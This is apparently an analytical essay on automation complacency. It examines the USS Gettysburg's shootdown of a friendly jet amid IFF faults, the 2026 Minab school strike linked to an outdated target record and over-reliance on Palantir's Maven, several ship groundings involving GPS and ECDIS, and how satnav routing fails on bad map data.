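- IFF had been malfunctioning for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns and a failure to display Mode 5, the current encrypted form.
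- Link 16, the data network through which friendly aircraft report their position and identity, had "noticeably degraded". It went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shooting.
- The crew had reduced the ship's own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead, was also having problems.

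A shift change made this worse. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the contacts for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg's crew had reasons to expect missiles rather than jets. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had taken no part in planning the strikes and that its watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Some sailors on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in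 Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025).

### Silence from a broken system

The investigation attributed the mistake partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This belief changed what "unknown" meant, because a contact's failure to reply to IFF is grounds for suspicion only when IFF is working.

In a hypothetical example, there are nine friendly jets in the air for every enemy missile, and an IFF system gets replies from 99% of the jets. A contact that doesn't reply then has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If the system is dead, nothing replies, and the chance stays at 10%, the same as before the query. A real IFF system can fail only some of the time, as this one did, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still be far too confident that a silent contact is a missile. A crew that also believes every friendly jet has landed will be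 even more confident, because it can think of nothing else the contact might be.

According to the published account, the ship's displays showed "unknown", whereas the Patriot's computer had supplied a false "missile" label. The crew made the missile identification themselves, wrongly assuming that the equipment would have recognised a friendly aircraft.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the Gettysburg's technology. This fits automation complacency better than anything that happened on the Vincennes, but it isn't a typical case, because the equipment had a bad record and the crew as a whole had good reason to check it. Predecessors or superiors could have warned the operators at the screens but didn't, so much of the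 failure was in reporting faults and handing over the watch.

### People who noticed

Unlike Carlson, several people spoke up that night, though mostly after the first missile had launched. On the strike group's staff, the military lawyer was the first to notice a problem, when he saw friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

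The Gettysburg fired its second missile 92 seconds after the first, according to WVTF. The crew of the second jet had a hand on the ejection handle when they saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed just behind them. The cruiser's crew then targeted a third jet, until someone aboard yelled "abort". The War Zone reports that people on the ship had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire.

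Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described doubts in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which Station HYPO published some months before the investigation came out. He wrote that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but had reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He also said that a woman on the carrier had announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Eyer relied on unnamed informants, which is not enough support for his details about individuals. His broader claim that software faults were delaying identification messages is more credible, because Navy officials later acknowledged faults in the software that handled IFF.

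According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before launching a missile and won't fire at an aircraft that returns a valid reply. If he is right, this last safeguard against shooting down a friendly aircraft was not an independent check, because it depended on the same IFF system that was failing.

The investigation concluded that the crew could have avoided the mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes its finding that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for intervening when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The published accounts do not list them all, so it is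 hard to judge how many were available to the people who fired and how many only to others in the group.

### Findings and repairs

Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said he had low situational awareness, which his team could not help him regain. Crowe, by contrast, had found that Rogers had no other "prudent or responsible course". One difference is that investigators thought Hodges could have understood and mitigated his ship's faulty equipment and poorly prepared crew before that night. They also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk, and that a proper assessment would have encouraged "a questioning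 attitude".

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It mentions no equipment faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. Anyone who read only the summary would think the crew had misused working equipment.

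Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown. One of them said the IFF problem extended beyond the Gettysburg and beyond cruisers, calling it "across the board". More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the same sustained combat operations. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. The official said the software work was still in progress a year after the shootdown.

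## An outdated target record and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US military's target record still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, although a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring base for about nine years. People who put a building on a target list may have years to find out what it is, whereas the Patriot and Aegis crews had seconds or minutes to identify a moving object.

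The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of the public detail comes from Bloomberg News, whose main account ran in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its sources include officials directly involved in the investigation, who all asked for anonymity. CNN and Semafor also relied on unnamed sources for what happened inside the military.

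### Counting the dead

The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, who gave a total of 156 in early April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists them as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. United Nations investigators later cited the prosecutor's figures, according to the Vietnamese news report *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* (Báo Gia Lai).

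Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But a CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026), attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children. The research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The prosecutor's figure is probably the safest to use because it is itemised, though it comes from an official of a country at war with the United States.

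### A school beside a missile base

US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, worked out the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The school and the base had once been one compound. ARY News dates the separating barrier and the school's own entrance to 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest builders had finished the work by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

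This information was public. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. He also argues that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. His argument may hold for a wall, but a playground seems more likely to have raised doubts even without that comparison.

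The base seems to have been real. In May, a US admiral said on the record that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. The UN investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Both statements can be true if the missiles were on the other side of the wall. In that case, the target record was right about most of the compound and wrong about the school. Such an error is hard to catch because new evidence of military activity at the site would seem to confirm the whole record.

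According to Bloomberg's sources, at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The staff who prepared the strike may have had no way to see these remarks, although the military had had them for more than six years.

### From the list to the launch

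Former military leaders described the usual procedure to Albergotti. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance, and probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of satellite images that picks out small changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one before the Minab strike.

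Bloomberg's unnamed officials described the rest of the sequence. In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard Corps' navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, with its uncorrected classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

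Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan a strike within one program. According to Albergotti, it can also suggest targets and help to rank them. Preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the aims of the operation, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Staff could have spent the saved hours on checking, but the officials say that the order for a massive first strike had also shortened the time for finalising targets.

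Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. These teams map where civilians live and work near a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials blame the lack of a review on the cuts and on a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised questions about the school.

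Suppose that a basic review of one target, with a recent satellite image and an internet search, takes half an hour. Reviewing a thousand targets would then take 500 hours, which is a little over a normal working week for ten people or more than 12 weeks for one person. The short deadline in February therefore matters less if the site had been on the list for years, because there was plenty of time to review it before anyone ordered an attack.

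The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as claiming that officials bypassed repeated warnings that outdated intelligence needed to be re-verified. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* reports that these warnings were in critical databases and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said this was done for "expediency" and contributed directly to the strike on the school.

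According to these reports, the warnings concerned intelligence on Iranian targets in general. It isn't clear that the Minab record carried its own warning. A warning that a record is old shows only that someone should recheck it, not that it is wrong.

### The dispute over Maven

Officials cited by Bloomberg say that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeated Bloomberg's summary of the investigation, which lists "over-reliance on artificial intelligence", flawed intelligence and outdated imagery as contributors.

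If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. Staff who believe a program checks the age of its data will take the lack of a warning as a sign that the data is current, much as the Gettysburg's crew took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign gave Albergotti a different explanation. They blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build the target lists. Critics had quickly suspected AI, partly because of reports that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the capture of the Venezuelan president. Albergotti concluded that this suspicion was wrong, and argued that AI might have prevented the strike because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

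The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources explained how the bad record came to exist, while Bloomberg's were partly explaining why nobody caught it later. Human analysts could have left the error in the database, and other staff could then have trusted Maven to find it. Neither group claims that Maven invented the target. Where the explanations do conflict, Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they took part in the investigation, which had barely started when Albergotti published. They may still have had reasons to emphasise some failures over others, and outsiders cannot check their account against the report.

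Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software at Minab. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract does. Palantir's denial is therefore compatible with the officials' account, because the software may have done everything the contract required while its users expected more from it.

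Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Maven did not do this adequately in February, and that the staff's expectation was mistaken. The new function would be an independent check only if it used evidence from outside the target record and the files derived from it.

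The evidence that automation complacency contributed to the Minab strike is incomplete. The officials refer to "some" personnel, and it is unclear whether those people handled the school site, whether they skipped a check because they trusted Maven, or what Maven displayed about the site. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had been warned about old intelligence and went ahead to save time, not because they trusted a machine too much. Haste and complacency could both have contributed, at different points in the process.

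### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian property. The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. Anzalone, in *UN Report* (2026), writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". That wording could give the impression that the attackers knew it was a school, which the mission did not conclude.

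The mission found that the attackers had been reckless. It said the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead with the strike, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and said that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence.

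The mission's account of that intelligence also differs from Bloomberg's. The mission says the United States relied on information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The officials cited by Bloomberg describe an old entry for a naval facility. Planners may have had both, but if they decided to strike mainly because of a new tip about a commander, the outdated record and Maven's ranking explain less of the decision.

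The report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As quoted by Gulf News, neither reply addressed whether anyone had verified the target.

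The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

### The Pentagon's unpublished report

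The White House said on 10 March that the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. A US official explained the delay since then by telling Cohen that more investigation was needed, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

Cohen's other sources complained that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage.

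In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon still called the investigation "ongoing".

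The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) says that a resolution to impeach Hegseth cited the reported cuts to civilian-harm staff before the strike. On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to refer the resolution to a committee, effectively killing it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. As of 22 November, the United States had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic.

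## Ships that ran aground while the electronic position looked right

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought they were in a shipping lane 17 miles further east, because the map display they steered by showed them there. The error had been growing for about 33 hours. Unlike the staff who prepared the Minab strike, who would have had to search for evidence that their target record was out of date, the ship's officers had a second navigation receiver on the bridge and could see the lights of Nantucket from the window.

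Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Distances at sea are in nautical miles (1,852 metres), and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.

### A loose antenna cable

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. He set the autopilot to follow a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The cable lay exposed on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB couldn't establish what had broken the connection. The signal seems to have returned briefly before it failed for good at about 13:12.

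Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, had set up the receiver to switch to dead reckoning when it lost the satellites. In this mode it estimated the ship's position from the last known one, using the heading from the gyrocompass, the speed from the speed log and the time elapsed. The estimate did not include sideways drift from wind or current.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways, and none of them worked:

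- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, in much smaller characters than the position itself.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
- It changed the "status bits" in the data it sent to the autopilot from valid to invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read them.

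The fourth failure came from a mismatch in how two manufacturers handled GPS data. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a GPS receiver to indicate that it was dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, therefore kept the ordinary GPS label on the data and relied on the status bits to signal the problem. STN Atlas assumed that anything labelled GPS came from satellites, and that a failed receiver would send blanks, stop sending, or repeat one position. The NTSB criticised STN Atlas more sharply, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard and could have made the autopilot read the status bits.

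### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot compared its own dead-reckoning estimate with the position from the receiver and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver had satellites, but once the cable failed, both positions were dead-reckoning estimates based on the same gyrocompass and speed log. Neither estimate accounted for the current that pushed the ship a mile to the west, so the difference between them stayed close to zero.

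A drift of 17 miles in 33 hours is about half a knot, well below walking pace. The NTSB calculated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for 10 to 11 miles, and that the wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift. The ship covered roughly 600 miles in that time, so it was off course by less than two degrees, too little for anyone on the bridge to feel. Yet at half a knot, the ship would have drifted 200 metres from its estimated position in about 13 minutes.

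The officers had some reason to expect an obvious warning if the GPS failed. For years the signal had occasionally become unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". The calculated position jumped, the map shifted on the radar screen, and the alarm usually went off. But with no signal at all, the position moved smoothly along the planned route. The NTSB used a term from earlier research, "primary/backup inversion", for the officers' habit of waiting for the backup alarm instead of reading the primary indicator, the letters on the receiver. This is automation complacency, although their experience with the system had encouraged it.

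### The evidence within reach

The best independent check was Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from stations on land. The ship's Loran-C receiver showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they were about 14 miles apart at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

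*A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003), a causal analysis based on the NTSB's findings, states that the ship's procedure was to cross-check every hour. According to the NTSB, however, the company's circular did not require officers to compare GPS with Loran-C. The master did require them to plot the position on a paper chart each hour, but they took the figures from the GPS receiver. The paper chart therefore always agreed with the electronic map, because both used the position from the same receiver.

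The depth alarm was another possible check. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours, where it would otherwise sound constantly. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

More evidence arrived that evening:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | What happened |
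|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target appears where the first buoy of the shipping lane should be | The chief officer takes it for that buoy without seeing it, because of glare from the setting sun |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship and gives a position far from the lane | There is no evidence that anyone on the bridge took it as a warning |
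| 21:45–22:10 | The lane's second buoy has not appeared | The second officer twice tells the master that he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves | The second officer takes manual control, and the master runs to the bridge |
| 22:25 | The master has found Nantucket on a second radar and ordered a hard turn | The ship grounds before the helmsman can respond |

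The chief officer probably saw a buoy marking a wreck some 15 miles from the buoy he expected, and by coincidence it appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. He should have confirmed which buoy it was, but he had at least looked for evidence outside the GPS, and what he saw seemed to agree with it.

The second officer's decisions are harder to excuse. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lane could not normally see. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six, which kept the island off the screen. He testified that he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". His reliance on the GPS is almost textbook automation bias. It explains why he believed the ship was on course, but not why he told the master he had seen a buoy when he hadn't.

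The master tried to check the ship's position by asking about the buoys several times and visiting the bridge repeatedly, but he looked at the same map and plotted positions as his officers. The NTSB thought it reasonable that nobody had responded to the fishing boat's call, which was not urgent, came in among conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position 17 miles from where the second officer thought the ship was.

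### The NTSB's finding, and its bearing on GPS interference

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system, the company's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It listed inadequate international standards for training and for equipment as contributing factors.

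The board wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It also noted that the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no classroom course or exam. STN Atlas sold simulator training, but Majesty Cruise Line had not bought it, and no rule required the company to. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

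Besides telling officers to pay attention, the board wanted bridge systems to compare positions from several independent receivers, and critical alarms to sound until someone silenced them. It also asked for "failure modes and effects analyses", in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences through the whole system. The board thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the Royal Majesty's problem before the ship sailed.

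Comparing independent sources also defends against deliberate interference with GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, which affects a receiver much as a broken antenna cable does. Spoofing is harder to detect because it feeds the receiver false signals that look genuine. The receiver may go on marking its positions as valid, and an autopilot that reads the status bits will accept them.

The Royal Majesty's position alarm could have detected a sudden false jump of more than 200 metres. It might have missed a slow change, because the autopilot restarted its own estimate from each GPS position it accepted. If a false signal moved the position by 50 metres between comparisons, no single step would trigger the alarm, and after 40 steps the position would be more than a mile off. A radar bearing on the coast or a depth reading would not have that error.

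### How an electronic chart warns of a shoal

The Royal Majesty's map was a simple overlay on a radar screen. Most large ships now have an electronic chart display and information system, or ECDIS, which combines official charts with the ship's position and can warn of shallow water ahead. International rules made it compulsory in stages between 2012 and 2018. Its warnings depend heavily on figures the crew enter.

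The tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a shoal in the Dover Strait, on 18 September 2013 while those figures were wrong. It was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. The *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, lists the settings investigators found on the ship's ECDIS.

| Feature | What it does | What investigators found |
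|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | Marks the depth line between safe and potentially unsafe water | 30 metres, the factory default, for a ship that extended 7.9 metres below the surface |
| Guard zone | Covers a wedge ahead of the ship and triggers an alarm if it crosses the safety contour | 15 minutes ahead, with dangers never highlighted on the screen |
| Safety depth | Triggers a grounding alarm if the water at the ship's position is shallower | 13 metres |
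| Cross-track limit | Triggers an alarm if the ship strays too far from its route | Zero |
| Automatic chart loading | Selects the chart with the most suitable scale | Off, with a more suitable chart available |
| Audible alarm | Draws attention to the warnings above | Silent, because nobody had configured the sound output |

To choose a safety contour, the crew start with the ship's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. They then allow for the tide and for "squat", which is how much lower a moving ship sits in shallow water. If the chart has no line at the chosen depth, the system uses the next deeper one, so a setting of 15 metres becomes 20 on a chart with lines every ten metres.

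A safety contour set very deep can hide a shoal by marking too much harmless water as unsafe. The Ovit crossed its 30-metre contour at 02:51, more than an hour and a half before it grounded. When investigators recreated the voyage in a simulator, the display looked considerably different with a 20-metre contour. The cross-track limit was set to zero, so any departure from the exact planned track counted as an error, and the log contained numerous alarms of this kind. Even with a working loudspeaker, these settings would have risked alarm fatigue.

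Another safeguard, the route check, examines a planned route for hazards before the ship sails. On the Ovit, it produced a long list of hazards that included the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. But the words "no alarms" also appeared in the lower half of the page. When investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, the officers took these words to mean that the route had no hazards.

### A correct position on a dangerous route

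The Ovit's screen showed its position correctly, unlike the Royal Majesty's. The ship was about 200 metres from its planned line, which ran straight over the bank. An inexperienced third officer had drawn the line without supervision. He had scrolled along each leg looking for dangers but missed the bank. The master did not check the plan before departure, and neither did the chief officer when he took over the watch.

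The chief officer then followed the line much as a motorist follows a satnav. Lit buoys marked the bank, and in a simulator they were visible from five miles away. A cadet acting as lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but did not report them. The Dover Coastguard's computer sounded an alarm as the ship approached the bank, but an unqualified operator, busy with another vessel, silenced it.

When the ship stopped at 04:34, the chief officer thought the engines had failed. The coastguard called to suggest that the ship might be on the bank, and he replied that he had an engine problem and about ten metres of water under the keel. He realised the ship was aground only when he zoomed in on the chart, 19 minutes after the grounding.

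He relied too much on the planned route, but automation bias explains only part of what went wrong. The computer had not chosen the route, and its own check had listed the danger. As on the Vincennes, the system held correct information that its users misread or never looked at.

The British cases give mixed evidence that training prevents such groundings. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel CFL Performer* (2008) reports that none of the watchkeeping officers had been trained in ECDIS, their main means of navigation. The Ovit's deck officers had all taken a general ECDIS course and another on their particular model, but they still couldn't use it properly. The master had found it embarrassing to ask questions in front of junior officers. Ten days before the Ovit grounded, an industry inspection noted that the officers held the right certificates and that the passage plan was well prepared.

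A broken alarm had also misled an earlier crew. In 2012, MAIB reported that the third officer of the CSL Thames had turned to avoid another vessel and had not noticed that he was heading into shallow water. The ship's ECDIS had an unsuitable safety contour, and its audible alarm did not work. Nobody on the bridge team knew the system well enough to question why the alarm never sounded.

The bulk carrier Muros ran aground on Haisborough Sand off Norfolk on 3 December 2016, in an accident much like the Ovit's. The CFL Performer had grounded on the same sandbank eight years earlier. SWZ Maritime's *ECDIS shortcuts contribute to grounding* (2019) reports that the master told the officer taking over at midnight to change to another route. The officer redrew the route on the ECDIS and set the autopilot to follow it. The new track crossed the sandbank, and the ship was aground by 02:48. MAIB (2017)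 found that the master had never seen or approved the revised plan.

The officer who had drawn the route was therefore also the one watching the ship follow it, on the same screen. Muros had a bridge alarm meant to detect an inattentive officer, but the lookout routinely reset it, so it could not show whether the officer was alert. The shipping news site gCaptain (2017) quotes the investigators as saying that the safeguards were "either overlooked, disabled or ignored".

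MAIB made no recommendations after the Muros grounding, but it began a study of how crews use ECDIS, having found that practice aboard the ship was not what regulators or manufacturers had envisaged. After the earlier Ovit grounding, its chief inspector, Steve Clinch, had written that crews could run approved systems with "key safety features disabled or circumvented", and had called for designs that depend less on human diligence. These cases show that installing ECDIS does not guarantee that anyone has checked the route, but they cannot show whether it is safer than paper charts, because accident reports do not cover the groundings it prevented.

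### An autopilot nobody knew was on

On 5 October 2024, the crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, were surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people aboard. They did not have a false position or a badly drawn route. At about 18:15, according to the shipping publication DCN, the ship was half a nautical mile from the reef, heading towards it at 6 knots, and the crew were preparing to turn to starboard. At that speed, the ship would reach the reef in about five minutes.

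The ship did not turn because the autopilot was still engaged, according to gCaptain's account of the final report. The crew were using the controls for the azimuth thrusters, propulsion units that swivel to steer the ship, but their steering commands had no effect in that mode. They concluded that the thruster controls had failed. The ship hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times, according to the NZ Herald. The crew took ten minutes to disengage the autopilot and regain full control of the propulsion. Everyone got off safely, but the ship caught fire and sank the next day.

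The New Zealand Defence Force statement *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) gives the direct cause of the grounding as a series of human errors that left the autopilot on when it should have been off. The crew did not realise it was still on. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* adds that they did not check whether the ship was under manual control, which would have been the quickest way to find the mistake.

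The crew were confused about the machine's mode, the state that determines what it does with a given input. Airline pilots have made similar mistakes. This is a poor example of automation bias because the crew did not place too much trust in the autopilot. They did not know it was steering, and they suspected a fault in equipment that was working.

The court also declined to treat the error as a complete explanation. Its final report, NZDF's *Court of Inquiry*, separates direct causes, without which the accident would not have occurred, from contributing factors. The court decided against looking for a single root cause because that risked focusing on one or two causes and missing how others had interacted. It identified 12 contributing factors, according to NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025).

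## Drivers who followed satellite navigation into danger

In most road accidents blamed on satellite navigation, the device locates the car correctly but directs it down a road that is unpaved, has too little headroom for a lorry or no longer exists. The tanker Ovit ran aground in a similar way, on a planned route that crossed a shoal, although its screen showed the ship's position correctly. Drivers and police often call the whole device "GPS", but strictly the name covers only the satellites that supply the position, not the map or the route.

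### How the software chooses a route

Navigation software treats the road network as a graph, in which each point is a junction and each link is a stretch of road between two junctions. It gives every link a number, usually the time a car needs to drive it, and looks for the route with the lowest total.

A standard method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start:

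1. Note the driving time from the start to each neighbouring junction.
2. Go to the junction with the lowest time so far and add the time for each link leading out of it. If this gives a faster way to another junction, replace that junction's old time.
3. Repeat until the destination has the lowest time of the junctions still waiting.

Commercial products use quicker variants of the method. It always finds the route with the lowest total, based on the values assigned to each stretch of road, but it cannot detect when a value is wrong.

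The software estimates how long a stretch of road takes to drive from its length and from attributes such as its surface, width, speed limit and whether it is open. In this invented example, a driver can take a main road to town or a back road that begins as a paved lane and becomes a dirt track. The database has no entry for the track's surface, so the software uses the speed of an ordinary country road.

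| | Main road | Back road, surface missing | Back road, surface recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 40 km at 80 km/h: 30 minutes | 4 km at 60 km/h: 4 minutes | 4 km at 60 km/h: 4 minutes |
| Second stretch | None | 15 km at 50 km/h: 18 minutes | 15 km at 15 km/h: 60 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 64 minutes |

Because one attribute is missing from the map data, the navigation system sends the driver down the track to save eight minutes, a saving the track won't deliver. If a flood has washed the track away, the driver can't get through at all, but the system will still estimate 22 minutes until someone records the flood.

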